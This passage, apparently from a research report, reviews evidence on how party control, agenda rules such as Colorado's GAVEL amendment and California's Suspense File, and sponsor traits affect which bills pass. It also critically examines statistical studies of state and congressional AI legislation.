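Sponsor information improves on the simple guess by about 8 percentage points, but adds less than 4 once the model has the committee and bill details, which contain some of the same information. The committee details include whether the sponsor sits on the committee and whether the sponsor belongs to the same party as its chair, so they partly measure the sponsor and party. Adding the wording last gains only 1.3 points, but Eidelman and colleagues used just the title and description, about 35 words on average, and full texts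 might have added more. When they also gave the model each bill's later amendments, votes and committee results, accuracy rose to 94%.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. The researchers tested each model on randomly chosen bills from the same years as the training bills, whereas Nay tested his model on Congresses not yet included in its training data. Predicting the outcomes of next year's bills is harder, particularly after an election has changed the members and committee chairs.

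The averages also hide large differences between states. Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party was the most useful piece of sponsor information in Wisconsin, which has strong parties, but among the least useful in Texas. Bipartisan sponsorship was one of the five best predictors in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but ranked below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania.

A low rank doesn't always mean that party is unimportant. In Illinois, majority sponsorship is among the model's 20 strongest features, while minority sponsorship ranks near the bottom compared with other states. The two features provide almost the same information, so a model that has used one gains little from the other.

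The most consistent predictor in the models built on committee and bill details was whether a sponsor sat on the committee that received the bill. It was among the top 20 features in 33 states. Committee members can argue for their bill at the committee's meetings, trade favours with the people who will vote on it, and learn early which clause is drawing objections. They may also introduce more bills on subjects their committee already wants to deal with.

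## What happens when the majority or the rules change

Sponsors in the majority pass more of their own bills, but it is hard to tell from their records how much of that comes from leaders' control of the agenda, because the majority also has more votes and its members often agree with each other anyway. Researchers can separate these causes better when a chamber's rules change while most of its members stay, or when control changes hands under the same rules. Very close elections also help, because luck largely decides who wins them.

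### Colorado's GAVEL amendment

Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins published a test of this kind in 2010, using the Colorado and California legislatures. Kousser's *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* (2010) describes the rules in both states.

In the late 1980s, the Republican leaders of Colorado's legislature could kill bills without a vote, in committee or on the way to the floor. Democratic members tried to change the rules from inside the legislature and failed. In 1988 a coalition of 23 groups, led by Colorado Common Cause and the Parent-Teacher Association, put the change on the ballot. Voters approved the GAVEL amendment, short for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator", by 72% to 28%.

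The change is useful to researchers because Colorado's voters imposed it. Legislators normally write their own rules, so strong leaders may just be a sign that the majority's members already agree. Colorado's leaders lost their powers against their will, while the membership stayed largely the same.

Hamm (2019) reports in *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research* that majority rolls then became more common in the Colorado House, and that the bills it passed tilted further to the left. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins judged a bill's direction from the votes, counting it as a move to the right if legislators right of centre were more likely to support it than those left of centre.

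Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of student notes on a 2005 draft of the study, describes rolls as rare with or without agenda control and the difference as very weak. According to the notes, the evidence on the direction of policy change is stronger, because the Republican majority let through far more bills that moved policy left after its leaders lost their powers.

The amendment still shapes how Colorado's legislators work. In *There Isn't an Option to "Pull" a bill in Colorado*, Colorado Senate Republicans explain that once a member has introduced a bill, only a majority vote in a committee or chamber should stop it. A majority that dislikes an AI bill can therefore still defeat it, but has to vote it down in public.

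### California's Suspense File

In California, two kinds of bill can be compared within the same session. After a bill leaves its policy committee, staff of the chamber's Appropriations Committee estimate its cost. When Kousser wrote, any bill that would cost the state at least $150,000 a year went onto a list called the Suspense File. It stayed there until a single hearing on a hundred or more bills, shortly before the deadline for reaching the floor.

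Just before that hearing, the chamber's top leaders meet the committee's chair and staff and decide which bills will get a vote, and the rest die. Leaders also often rewrite the bills that survive, and committee members who resist can lose their seats, as two senators did in 2005 and another two in 2007. Cheaper bills skip this process because the rules guarantee them a vote, but a bill that creates a state office to oversee AI companies could easily cost more than $150,000 a year.

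Democrats controlled the Assembly, California's lower chamber, in the 1993–94 session that Cox, Kousser and McCubbins studied. If its leaders used the Suspense File as the cartel theory predicts, they would have held back bills that moderate Democrats and Republicans could pass together over other Democrats' objections. Fewer such bills should appear among those that came off the file.

Kousser reports that eight of the bills released from the file (8%) passed with this kind of centre-right coalition, compared with 84 of the bills that never went on it (14%). The percentages imply about 100 bills in the first group and 600 in the second. At the second group's rate, about 14 of the released bills would have passed this way, so the leaders' screening seems to have removed about six. With so few bills, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten.

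Expensive bills might also differ from cheap ones in ways that affect the vote, but the average floor vote was similar, at 60–13 for bills from the Suspense File and 61–10 for the others. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins also matched bills that went through the same committee and had similar effects on the budget, and got similar results.

The Suspense File also made the Assembly look more divided. Few members appeared near the middle of a left–right scale based only on votes on Suspense File bills, but the same members looked more moderate in their votes on cheaper bills. Leaders had removed many of the bills on which moderates would have crossed party lines, so a count of party-line votes can exaggerate how much members disagree.

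The minority did badly even where leaders lacked these powers. The chamber's median member usually belongs to the majority party, so the majority would win most votes even if its leaders never pressed anyone. The published study isolates the effect of the agenda rules but does not separate persuasion by leaders from prior agreement among members. It therefore does not establish that informal pressure from leaders must matter more than their formal control of the agenda, which is the conclusion in Wikisum's notes on the study.

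### Agenda rules across the states

Two states are too few to show whether such rules matter generally. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman studied all 99 state chambers, using a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures and their own survey of legislative clerks. They recorded whether the majority could block bills in committee and whether it controlled the calendar that decides which bills move from committee to the floor. According to Hamm's summary of their 2013 results, majority rolls, in which a bill passes despite opposition from most of the majority party, were significantly rarer where leaders could block bills at both points.

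Other rules can weaken those powers. In a 2014 study described in *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner, 2023), Jackman found that committees were less able to protect the majority where the full chamber had to approve committee members, or where a majority of the chamber could use a discharge petition to force a particular bill out of committee. A sponsor whose bill is stuck in committee therefore has more options in some states than in others.

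Leaders' control also depends on members wanting to stay in politics. Jennifer Clark compared three groups of legislators in five states: those forced out by term limits who were not seeking another office, those forced out who were running for higher office, and those who could stay. Hamm reports that legislators who were leaving and not running again were less loyal to the party on procedural votes than returning colleagues. This fits the cartel theory, which ties that loyalty to members' wish to win elections.

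Rare majority rolls do not by themselves show that the rules changed any policy. Crosson (2019), in *Stalemate in the States*, measured policy change directly by the number of bills states passed and how far they complied with the Affordable Care Act between 1995 and 2014. He argues that calendar control adds the majority's leaders to those who can stop a bill. This usually widens the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that nobody can change.

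Crosson found less policy change in states where that interval was wider. He then matched states on how far apart their legislators' preferences were, and still found a strong negative relationship between leaders' calendar control and policy change. States with different rules may differ in other ways that matching misses, so this is weaker evidence of cause than Colorado's amendment. But Crosson's study covers far more states and measures something closer to the number of laws.

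Rules do not always favour the majority. Howard and Provins (2026), in *When Process Becomes Power*, distinguish rules that strengthen the majority, such as control over committee assignments, rules that restrain it without giving the minority new powers, such as guaranteed debating time, and rules that let the minority delay a bill or force a vote on one. They expected rules that favour one party to matter most in committee, where chairs choose which bills advance. Because the effects vary by stage, a minority-party sponsor may get a hearing under one rule but lose the bill under another when it reaches the floor calendar.

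### When control changes but the rules stay

Under a Republican majority, 4.5% of recorded votes in the New Hampshire House rolled the majority party. The rate fell to 0.9% after Democrats won control in the 2012 election, then rose to 20% after Republicans won the chamber back in 2014. Rules on committees and calendars rarely change, so they cannot easily explain these swings.

Shor and Kistner found the same pattern in much of the country. They collected 687,415 floor votes on bills in all 50 states between 2011 and 2023. Majority rolls made up 1.6% of votes in chambers with Republican majorities and 0.4% in chambers with Democratic ones. The US House had 41 majority rolls between 1991 and 2018, or 0.6% of its votes on final passage, according to *Describing the Data*, a chapter of an online book on state legislation.

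Any difference in rules between Republican and Democratic states does not account for the gap. In most states where both parties held a majority during the period, rolls were more common under Republicans. Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Arkansas were among the exceptions. In Colorado, the roll rate under Republicans was more than ten times the rate under Democrats, even though the GAVEL amendment applied to both.

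The party of a bill's sponsors also matters. The table shows the percentage of bills that rolled the majority, by who sponsored them and which party controlled the chamber.

| Party of the bill's sponsors | Democratic majority | Republican majority |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Both parties | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Republicans only | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Democratic sponsors sometimes get a bill through a Republican chamber against the wishes of most Republicans, but Republican sponsors rarely do this in a Democratic chamber. Even the highest figure is below 6%, so a sponsor from the minority party can normally expect to need the support of most majority-party members, or at least the party's consent.

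Part of the explanation is that some Republican majorities are more divided. Shor and Kistner split each party's members in a chamber into thirds by ideology. The most liberal third of Republicans voted to roll their own party on 1.8% of votes, compared with 0.4% for the most conservative third. Republican majorities with a wider spread of views also had more rolls, but Democratic majorities did not show this pattern. Shor and Kistner conclude that existing theories do not explain the difference between the parties.

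A low roll rate is ambiguous evidence of party power. If a chamber holds 1,000 votes in a year and 12 of them roll the majority, its roll rate is 1.2%. Its leaders may have held back another 50 bills that would have passed over their party's objections. If they had allowed votes on all 50, the rate would have been 5.9%. The recorded rate is 1.2% whether or not those bills existed. Researchers can count the rolls that happened, but they have to use rule changes or comparisons between chambers to infer the ones that leaders prevented.

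Roll rates are even less useful for issues that do not divide the parties. A roll occurs when a bill passes even though most of the majority party opposes it. If most members of both parties support an AI bill, passing it cannot cause a roll, whichever party has the majority. Leaders may still let the bill die because floor time is short, a company objects or they dislike the sponsor, but the roll rate would not show this.

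Shor and Kistner compared 19 issue areas. Republican majorities were rolled most often on small business, followed by other economic subjects such as tax and insurance. Democratic majorities were rolled most often on manufacturing, communication, and sports and recreation. None of the areas is technology or AI, and AI bills could fall into several of them.

### Polarization, unity and narrow margins

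The researchers who built the state effectiveness scores used them to test when the majority's advantage is largest. For each chamber in each two-year term, nearly 900 cases in all, they subtracted the median minority-party member's score from the median majority-party member's score. A larger gap means that the majority's bills advance further relative to the minority's.

The majority's advantage was larger when the two parties were further apart ideologically, by 0.075 for each standard deviation of distance, on a scale where the average legislator scores 1. It was also larger when the majority's members agreed more with each other, by 0.10 for each standard deviation of agreement. Both results support Aldrich and Rohde's theory of conditional party government.

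The majority party's advantage was also larger when its majority was narrow. In 2017–18, Republicans held the Arkansas Senate by 26 seats to 9 and the Colorado Senate by a single seat. Based on seat margin alone, the model predicts an advantage 0.24 points larger in Colorado than in Arkansas. A likely reason is that a party at risk of losing control wants achievements of its own to show voters and has less reason to share credit with the other side.

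The 0.24 figure is a prediction from one variable, and other differences between the two states could offset it. The analysis compares chambers whose politics differ in many ways, so it does not prove that a majority would treat the minority worse if its margin narrowed. But it suggests that a minority-party champion of an AI bill faces the worst odds in a closely divided, polarized chamber.

Shor and Kistner found that as polarization increased within a state, majorities passed more of the measures they favoured but also suffered more rolls, although the theory predicts fewer. The effectiveness scores mainly capture the increase in measures passed. A polarized majority may be better at passing its programme and still sometimes fail to stop its dissenters from joining the other party to pass bills that most of the majority opposes.

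Bills also pass less often when the parties split control of the legislature. *Describing the Data*, whose figures appear to come mainly from health bills, reports that about a quarter of bills pass when one party controls both chambers, but just over 10% pass when each party controls one. The states in the two groups differ in other ways, so split control may not explain the whole gap. Still, helping a party win one chamber may reduce the number of bills that pass, including bills that party likes, if the other party keeps the second chamber.

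### Close elections and policy

In 1948, Ohio's Democrats won the governorship and both legislative chambers, but they passed no major new liberal policies in the next two years. North Carolina's Republicans gained similar control in 2012, then cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax, relaxed gun laws and tightened restrictions on abortion. In *Incremental Democracy*, Caughey, Warshaw and Xu (2017) examined which case was more typical.

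They scored how liberal each state's policies were in every year from 1936 to 2014, using nearly 150 policies, from welfare payments to the death penalty. If one state scores a unit higher than another, the share of its yes-or-no policies set to the liberal option is about 14 percentage points higher. In 2010, scores ranged from −2.29 in Mississippi to 2.02 in Massachusetts.

Comparing Democratic states with Republican ones would mix the effect of party control with that of public opinion, since liberal voters elect Democrats and also push Republicans to the left. Caughey and colleagues therefore compared states where Democrats barely won with states where they barely lost. These states should be alike on average except for who won, so later differences between them are probably due to the election result.

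This is straightforward for governors, but control of a chamber depends on many races. The researchers measured how close the minority party came to a majority from its narrowest defeats. If Democrats were two seats short and lost their two closest races by 3 and 4 percentage points, their distance from control would be the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The method covers state lower chambers from 1968 to 2012. It excludes state senates because usually only some of their seats are up for election in a given year.

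Caughey and colleagues' second method was to follow all states over time. The table shows how far Democratic control moved policy to the left, in units of the scale.

| Method | Governor | Lower chamber | Upper chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close elections, whole period, after one year | 0.03 | 0.05 | not estimated |
| Close elections, recent decades, after one year | about 0.06 | 0.08 | not estimated |
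| Same states over time, simple comparison | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Same states over time, adjusted for recent policy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Even the recent estimate for a lower chamber, a shift of 0.08, is small. It equals about 1.1 percentage points of a state's yes-or-no policies. The data covered 45 such policies for 2010, so a new Democratic majority would change about half of one policy in its first year. The difference between Mississippi and Massachusetts was more than 50 times as large as this shift.

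The effect of winning a lower chamber did not grow in the second year, and by the fourth it had disappeared. Voters may be one reason, since a party that narrowly wins a legislature becomes less likely to control it later. The other party can then reverse some of what the first party did.

The last two rows show how easily a simpler study could exaggerate the effect of party control. Comparing a state with itself at different times gives an estimate of 0.17 for the lower chamber, but a state's policies may already be moving left when Democrats win the chamber. Adjusting for the state's policies in the previous two years lowers the estimate to 0.03.

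Caughey and colleagues also found that a party gained little extra policy change from winning more than a bare majority. They found no clear evidence that holding the governorship and both chambers together changed policy more than the sum of their separate effects. One more seat therefore seems to change policy mainly when it decides which party controls the chamber.

Party control could still have a large effect on a single bill, even though its average effect is small. Most of the policies in the data do not come up for a serious vote in any given year, so a new majority could decide the few that do and still barely change the average. AI regulation was not among the policies, and a safety bill may not fit the left–right scale. The effect of party control was larger where the parties' voters and legislators were further apart, which suggests it would also be larger for AI safety bills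 if the parties came to disagree about them.

The close-election estimates also come from places where either party could have won. They are less informative about Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades and a few more votes in a few districts would not have changed who set the agenda.

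## Statistical studies of which AI bills pass

The research on rule changes and close elections covers state policy in general but did not include AI regulation. A few research groups have modelled AI bills directly, using samples of 150 to 1,419 bills. Their findings on both party and sponsors conflict.

### Party control and a state's AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 AI bills from a National Conference of State Legislatures database last updated in August 2022. Twenty-seven of the bills (15%) had become law.

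The study tracks states rather than individual bills. Each state gets a 0 for every year from 2017 until it passes its first AI law, gets a 1 that year, and then leaves the data. A logistic regression estimates how each characteristic of a state changes the odds of a 1. Political scientists call this an event-history model. A second version keeps states in the data after their first law, so later laws also count.

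States where Democrats held a trifecta were more likely to adopt an AI law, but the result is significant only at the 10% level. If Democratic control made no difference, chance would produce a relationship this strong up to one time in ten. The governor's party, the average ideology of the state's legislators and Donald Trump's share of the vote had no significant relationship with adoption. States adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high. Parinandi and colleagues attribute this to legislators' fear of seeming to favour a technology that destroys jobs.

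The supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* reports a related model that scores the outcome as no AI bill that year (0), introduction (1), passage by one chamber (2), passage by both chambers (3) or the governor's approval (4). The coefficient for a Democratic trifecta is 0.834, with a standard error of 0.439. If the model is an ordered logit, like the paper's other models, the odds of reaching a higher stage are about 2.3 times as large under a Democratic trifecta. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 5.4, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

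Having a Democratic governor is associated with 1.5 times the odds of passage, but the interval of 0.6 to 3.6 is too wide to show that governors don't matter. The comparison is also narrow. Because every Democratic trifecta includes a Democratic governor, the coefficient mainly compares Democratic governors without a trifecta to Republican governors.

The scale counts both introducing and passing bills, so a condition that only encouraged members to introduce more bills would raise a state's score even if none passed. This may explain why Trump's vote share has a significant negative coefficient in this model but not in the adoption model. When Parinandi and colleagues modelled introductions separately, states that supported Trump introduced fewer AI bills, while a Democratic trifecta made no significant difference.

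One or two unusual states can change the results because the models use many variables to explain few laws. The supplement's model has 15 explanatory variables and the adoption models have a similar list, but there were only 27 laws. That is fewer than two laws per variable, and a common rule of thumb is about ten.

The inflation result is weaker than its significance level suggests. The researchers used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the variable takes only about six values. Anything else that differed between those years, such as the pandemic's effect on legislative sessions, could produce the same pattern.

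According to a footnote, the researchers also tried a variable for whether one party controlled both chambers, but it was dropped from the model because it predicted adoption perfectly. This could happen if, for example, every adoption came from a legislature under one party. A logistic regression can't estimate a finite effect in such a case.

Divided legislatures are rare, so the fact that none of the 27 laws came from one is weaker evidence for party control than it looks. In *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, Langehennig (2025) reports 28 Republican legislatures, 19 Democratic ones and two with split control. If each of the 27 laws were equally likely to come from any of those 49 legislatures, the chance that none came from a divided one would be about one in three.

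### Party and floor votes

Parinandi and colleagues also collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Two coders read the bills and classified each one as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. They included a Colorado bill on how state agencies use facial recognition in this category, but not a Utah law setting up AI partnerships between universities and businesses.

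The model predicts that a Democrat has a 99.8% chance of voting yes on a consumer-protection bill and a Republican an 84% chance, with other factors held constant. Conservative members were less likely to vote yes on these bills, and members of the committee responsible for the bill were more likely to do so. On other AI bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference.

Party therefore predicted how legislators voted but did not threaten these bills' passage, because 84% support among Republicans is far more than any bill needs. The data cover only bills that reached the floor. If leaders held back bills that most of their members opposed, as they did with California's Suspense File, the remaining votes would show similarly high support. The figures do not show whether Republican leaders blocked other consumer-protection bills.

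AI votes also became more partisan over the period, and by the last year they divided the parties more, on average, than votes on other subjects. However, the formula for the index behind this finding, printed in a footnote, compares how lopsided each party's vote was but ignores which side each party took, so it would score a strict party-line vote at zero, the same as a unanimous one. This is probably a misprint, but the trend would be unreliable if the calculations used that formula.

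In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data end in 2022. At that point, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, few voters or lobbyists paid attention to AI bills.

### The sponsor's party and its power

A study that compares all Republican sponsors with all Democratic ones averages together sponsors whose parties hold very different amounts of power in their states. Republicans, for example, are the governing party in Texas but a small minority in California.

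For the 2025 doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim collected the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and used logistic regression to estimate which factors predicted passage. Bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsor was aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Kim concludes that this alignment plays a key role in a bill's success, beyond partisan identity.

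This supports the party-control explanation more than the champion explanation. The aligned sponsors had allies running the chambers and in the governor's office, and many of them probably also chaired committees. They did not necessarily work harder or have more skill. Their advantage would pass to other members if the majority changed, so it does not show that a new majority would pass fewer AI laws.

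Bills with more cosponsors were also more likely to pass, as were bills in states with more technology jobs and greater institutional capacity. Bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, more educated residents or a higher Republican share of the presidential vote. Kim's abstract gives the direction of these relationships but not their size, so it does not show whether alignment matters more than cosponsors.

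### Reaching the floor and becoming law

A model with a single outcome treats a bill that dies in committee and a bill that the governor vetoes as the same failure. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (2026), avoided this with a two-stage hurdle model of 1,419 bills from all 50 states, introduced between 2017 and 2026. It splits a bill's chance of becoming law into two parts:

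P(law) = P(floor vote) × P(law, given a floor vote)

Each part has its own regression. The regression for floor votes includes all the bills, but the one for enactment includes only those that reached the floor, so a characteristic can matter at one stage and not the other.

Suppose that 500 bills have sponsors from both parties and 500 do not. In each group, 200 bills reach the floor, where 120 of the bipartisan bills and 60 of the others go on to become law. An ordinary regression would show that bipartisan bills pass twice as often (24% against 12%). The hurdle model would also show that the whole difference arises after bills reach the floor. Recruiting a sponsor from the other party would therefore not help a bill that is stuck in committee.

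Khan and colleagues report that referral to a specialist committee is the main barrier to a floor vote, and that alignment across the parties determines which bills are enacted. They also report that states enact AI bills at eight times the federal rate. If their federal rate is the 2% from the congressional study described below, the states' rate would be about 16%, close to MultiState's figure for 2024.

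The committee finding could mean that specialist committees hold back the bills they receive, or that bills fare worse when leaders send them to other committees. The abstract is compatible with both readings, which imply opposite advice for a sponsor. Either way, leaders usually choose the committee, so part of the apparent committee effect may be the majority's control of the agenda.

The meaning of cross-party alignment also depends on when the researchers measured it. Support from both parties when a bill is introduced could help it pass, but their support in the final vote is almost the same thing as passing, so it would explain little about why bills pass.

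Another weakness of hurdle models is that the bills in the enactment stage are a selected group. If leaders allowed a vote on a divisive bill only when its sponsor had secured enough votes, every divisive bill in that stage would have an unusually capable sponsor, and the model would understate how much division harms AI bills in general. It would also omit the sponsor's contribution unless it included a measure of sponsor skill.

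### Combinations of state conditions

Researchers who track AI bills for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used a different method called qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). QCA looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome, whereas a regression estimates what each variable contributes when the others stay fixed. In QCA, several combinations can lead to the same result.

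In the usual version, researchers score each state from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a group, such as high-income states. A state's score for a combination of groups is the lowest of its separate scores. If a state scores 0.9 for high income and 0.6 for leaning Democratic, it scores 0.6 for the combination.

Coverage measures how much of the outcome a combination accounts for. For each state, researchers take the lower of its scores for the combination and for the outcome. They add up these lower scores and divide by the sum of the outcome scores. For example, three states might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the combination and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 on the outcome. The lower scores (0.8, 0.6 and 0.2) add up to 1.6 and the outcome scores to 2.4, so coverage is about 0.67. The combination accounts for most of the outcome in the first two states but little of it in the third, which reached the outcome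 some other way.

In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the number of AI bills introduced. High numbers were associated with two combinations: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. Low numbers were associated with a Republican-leaning electorate, with an older and poorer population, or with an older population and a Republican governor.

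Langehennig found a similar pattern in a count of AI bills in 43 states in 2023–24. Democratic legislatures with long sessions and large staffs, such as those of California and New York, introduced many bills, while Idaho, Kentucky and North Dakota introduced one each. But Virginia, which Langehennig classes as divided, ranked fifth, and Republican Texas ranked seventh.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) recorded the status of 386 bills on 20 October 2025. Passage rates varied widely by subject. Of 114 bills on governance, such as those setting up institutions to oversee AI, 44 had passed (38.6%), compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust and a still lower share of bills protecting individuals. The researchers suspect that many of the governance bills were routine proposals with support from both parties.

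Because few bills had passed, the study analysed the conditions associated with bills not passing, and it counted bills that were still active as not passed. The strongest conditions were a weak business environment and a workforce with few technical skills. Qualitative comparative analysis does not assume that the causes of failure are the reverse of the causes of success, so this result does not show that a strong business environment helps bills pass.

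The same researchers also looked separately at bills that had not failed. Of the governance bills, 64 were still active, 44 had passed and only 6 had failed. Since about 95% had not failed, this outcome is little help in identifying which bills succeed.

A Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state was one of the combinations associated with bills not passing. Denford and colleagues suggest that Republican legislatures in these states block bills to deny the governor a victory. But their data cannot test this explanation because they measured how each state votes, not which party controls its legislative chambers.

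The method's six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, but there are only 50 states to compare. Some combinations therefore have no example, and a simplified result can depend on how the researchers treat them.

### Why the party results conflict

Kim found that bills were less likely to pass in states with a higher Republican vote share. But in the Vanderbilt figures, about 30% of AI bills in states that Trump won had become law by August 2025, compared with 13% elsewhere.

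State wealth probably explains part of the conflict. Many large, rich states vote Democratic and introduce many bills that don't pass, which lowers the Democratic success rate in a simple comparison. Kim's model has separate variables for the size of the economy and education, both with negative coefficients, so it can attribute much of the low success rate to them. The model then compares Republican and Democratic states of similar wealth and education, and the Democratic states do better. Denford and colleagues also found higher failure rates in richer and more educated states.

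Neither result isolates the effect of party. Wealthy states may pass a smaller share of AI bills because their legislators introduce bills that are harder to pass, or because technology companies have more influence there. The two datasets also cover different years and use different definitions of an AI bill.

### Three laws from 150 bills in Congress

In *From Proposals to Enactment* (2025), Khan, Rushdi and Akengin studied 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, and none was about AI safety. According to the study's poster, 89 bills stalled in committee, 26 had no action after introduction, 14 expired, 13 stalled on a calendar waiting for a floor vote, and one was voted down. Together with the three that passed, these add up to 146 bills, leaving four unaccounted for.

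The study's main figure is an "action rate" of 4.23%, compared with 6.25% for all bills. It defines this rate as the number of bills passed or declined divided by the number proposed, which gives 4 out of 150, or 2.67%. No whole number of bills out of 150 gives 4.23%, since six would be 4.0% and seven would be 4.67%. Six out of 142 would fit, so the researchers may have used an earlier version of the data. The correct figure would widen the gap, so the mistake does not favour their argument. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for closing the gap between AI development and regulation, also uses the 4.23% figure.

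The action rate is also an odd measure of progress, because a bill that Congress votes down raises it as much as a bill that becomes law. Enactment is easier to compare. According to *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024), roughly 3% of all bills in the five Congresses from 2009 to 2018 became law. At that rate, about 4 or 5 of the 150 AI bills would have passed, and three or fewer would pass by chance about a third of the time. These numbers are too small to show that Congress treats AI bills worse than other bills.

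Two features of the data make enactment look rarer than it is. The study groups bills introduced in 2025, which could still pass until that Congress ends in January 2027, with bills that can no longer pass. A count of bills that pass on their own would also exclude any AI bill whose text became law inside a must-pass bill, a route that Kroeger, Volden and colleagues found more common than passage on its own.

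The study also used a logistic regression to identify what makes AI bills stall. Its 12 variables were eight subject categories, the chamber, the sponsor's party, whether the sponsors came from both parties, and the number of sponsors. Only the number of sponsors was significant, with more sponsors making a bill more likely to stall (coefficient 0.807, p = 0.027). The abstract calls this "statistically significant evidence" that more sponsors hurt a bill's progress.

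The result is not statistically significant after the correction that the researchers say they used. A p-value of 0.027 means that a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance 2.7% of the time if the variable had no effect. But with 12 variables, if none had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this small about 28% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 12 tests, the threshold is 0.0042, and the p-value of 0.027 is more than six times that. The table's p-values probably don't already include the correction. If they did, they would be 12 times the originals, so every original would have to be below 0.07, even for variables that seem to have no effect.

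None of the other variables came close to significance, with p-values of 0.17 for the chamber, 0.57 for bipartisan sponsorship and 0.68 for the sponsor's party. With so few successes, the study could easily have missed a real effect of any of them.

### Why sponsor numbers point in opposite directions

Kim found that state AI bills with more cosponsors were more likely to pass, while in the congressional study, bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Both results could be true, since Congress and state legislatures work differently, but the congressional result may be an effect of timing.

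*How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) explains that members can cosponsor a bill until their chamber passes it, so coalitions grow after introduction. Suppose two House bills each gain two cosponsors a month. One passes the House after three months with six cosponsors, and the other stays in committee for 20 months and gains 40. The second bill has more cosponsors because it stalled, but a regression that uses the final count would suggest that the extra cosponsors made it stall.

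Researchers can avoid this by counting only the cosponsors who signed when the bill was introduced. That still would not prove that cosponsors help a bill pass, because uncontroversial bills attract more of them. The same objection applies to Kim's result. Some members also sign bills to show support for a cause, without expecting the bill to pass.

The poster does not specify which endpoints count as stalling in the regression, and this may matter as well. If only the 89 bills that stalled in committee count, the comparison group consists mostly of bills that had no action or expired. The coefficient for number of sponsors would then mostly reflect a difference between two kinds of unsuccessful bill and have little to do with passage.

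The coefficient is also hard to interpret without its unit. If the unit were one sponsor, ten more sponsors would multiply the odds of stalling by about 3,000, which is implausible. The researchers probably rescaled the variable, so the coefficient describes a larger difference in the number of sponsors.

The poster says its finding agrees with research on broad coalitions because such coalitions prolong debate. The larger studies by Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman and by Dobson suggest the opposite, since they linked cosponsors from the other party with greater effectiveness. These studies measured who the cosponsors were, which is probably more informative than how many there were.

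### Repeated bills and revealing summaries

Statistical models usually treat each bill as a separate attempt to make law, but many AI bills are copies of others. Kim found that legislators often reintroduced the same text in later sessions, and that near-identical bills appeared within the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 bills, reports that repeated text is common within a state, while copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions.

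When identical bills are introduced in both chambers, usually only one can become law, so the other counts as a failure even though its sponsors got what they wanted. A bill that passes on its fourth attempt adds three failures and one success to the data. This lowers the success rate of persistent sponsors, who are likely to include the most committed champions. Counting each version separately also overstates the amount of independent evidence.

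Researchers could instead group all versions of a proposal and check whether any became law. That requires comparing the text of every bill, as the ACLU (2026) and researchers at Brown University did for 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025. They studied the bills' themes and wording and found that proposals often borrow language from one another, but they did not model which bills passed.

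Another problem is that a bill's description may reveal whether it passed. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models analyse AI policy, including whether they can forecast which AI bills become law. Its summaries gave away the outcome for most US bills, so it also tested the models on titles alone. The general prediction models for legislation had a similar problem with bill texts revised during the legislative process. Studies of AI bills that take cosponsors, committee action or wording from a bill's final record face the same risk.

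### Legislator priority and severe risks

None of these studies measures legislator priority. The table shows what they used to represent parties and sponsors.

| Study | Bills | Outcome | Party measures | Sponsor measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 181 | State adopts an AI law | Trifecta, governor's party, legislators' ideology, Trump vote | None |
| Kim | over 600 | Bill passes | Sponsor's alignment with legislature and governor, presidential vote | Number of cosponsors |
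| Khan and colleagues, states | 1,419 | Floor vote, then enactment | Cross-party alignment | None reported |
| Denford and colleagues, passage | 386 | Bills not passed, not failed or active | Governor's party, state's voting pattern | None |
| Khan and colleagues, Congress | 150 | Bill stalls | Sponsor's party, bipartisan sponsorship | Number of sponsors |

The number of cosponsors is the closest substitute for a measure of legislator priority, but it is a poor one because an easy bill can attract many cosponsors with little effort from its sponsor. None of the studies reports using the sponsor's past effectiveness, time spent on AI or earlier bills on the subject. Whether or not they find that party matters, the studies therefore don't compare its effect with that of a sponsor who makes the bill a priority.

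A few researchers discuss policy entrepreneurs without measuring them. In their analysis of bill introductions, Denford and colleagues found that the conditions they studied explained transparency bills poorly, and speculated that these bills may depend more on policy entrepreneurship. In his Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi said he thought consumer groups had been the entrepreneurs behind consumer-protection laws, and large technology companies behind laws promoting the industry. If he is right, a study that looks only at sponsors could credit legislators with work done by outside organisations.

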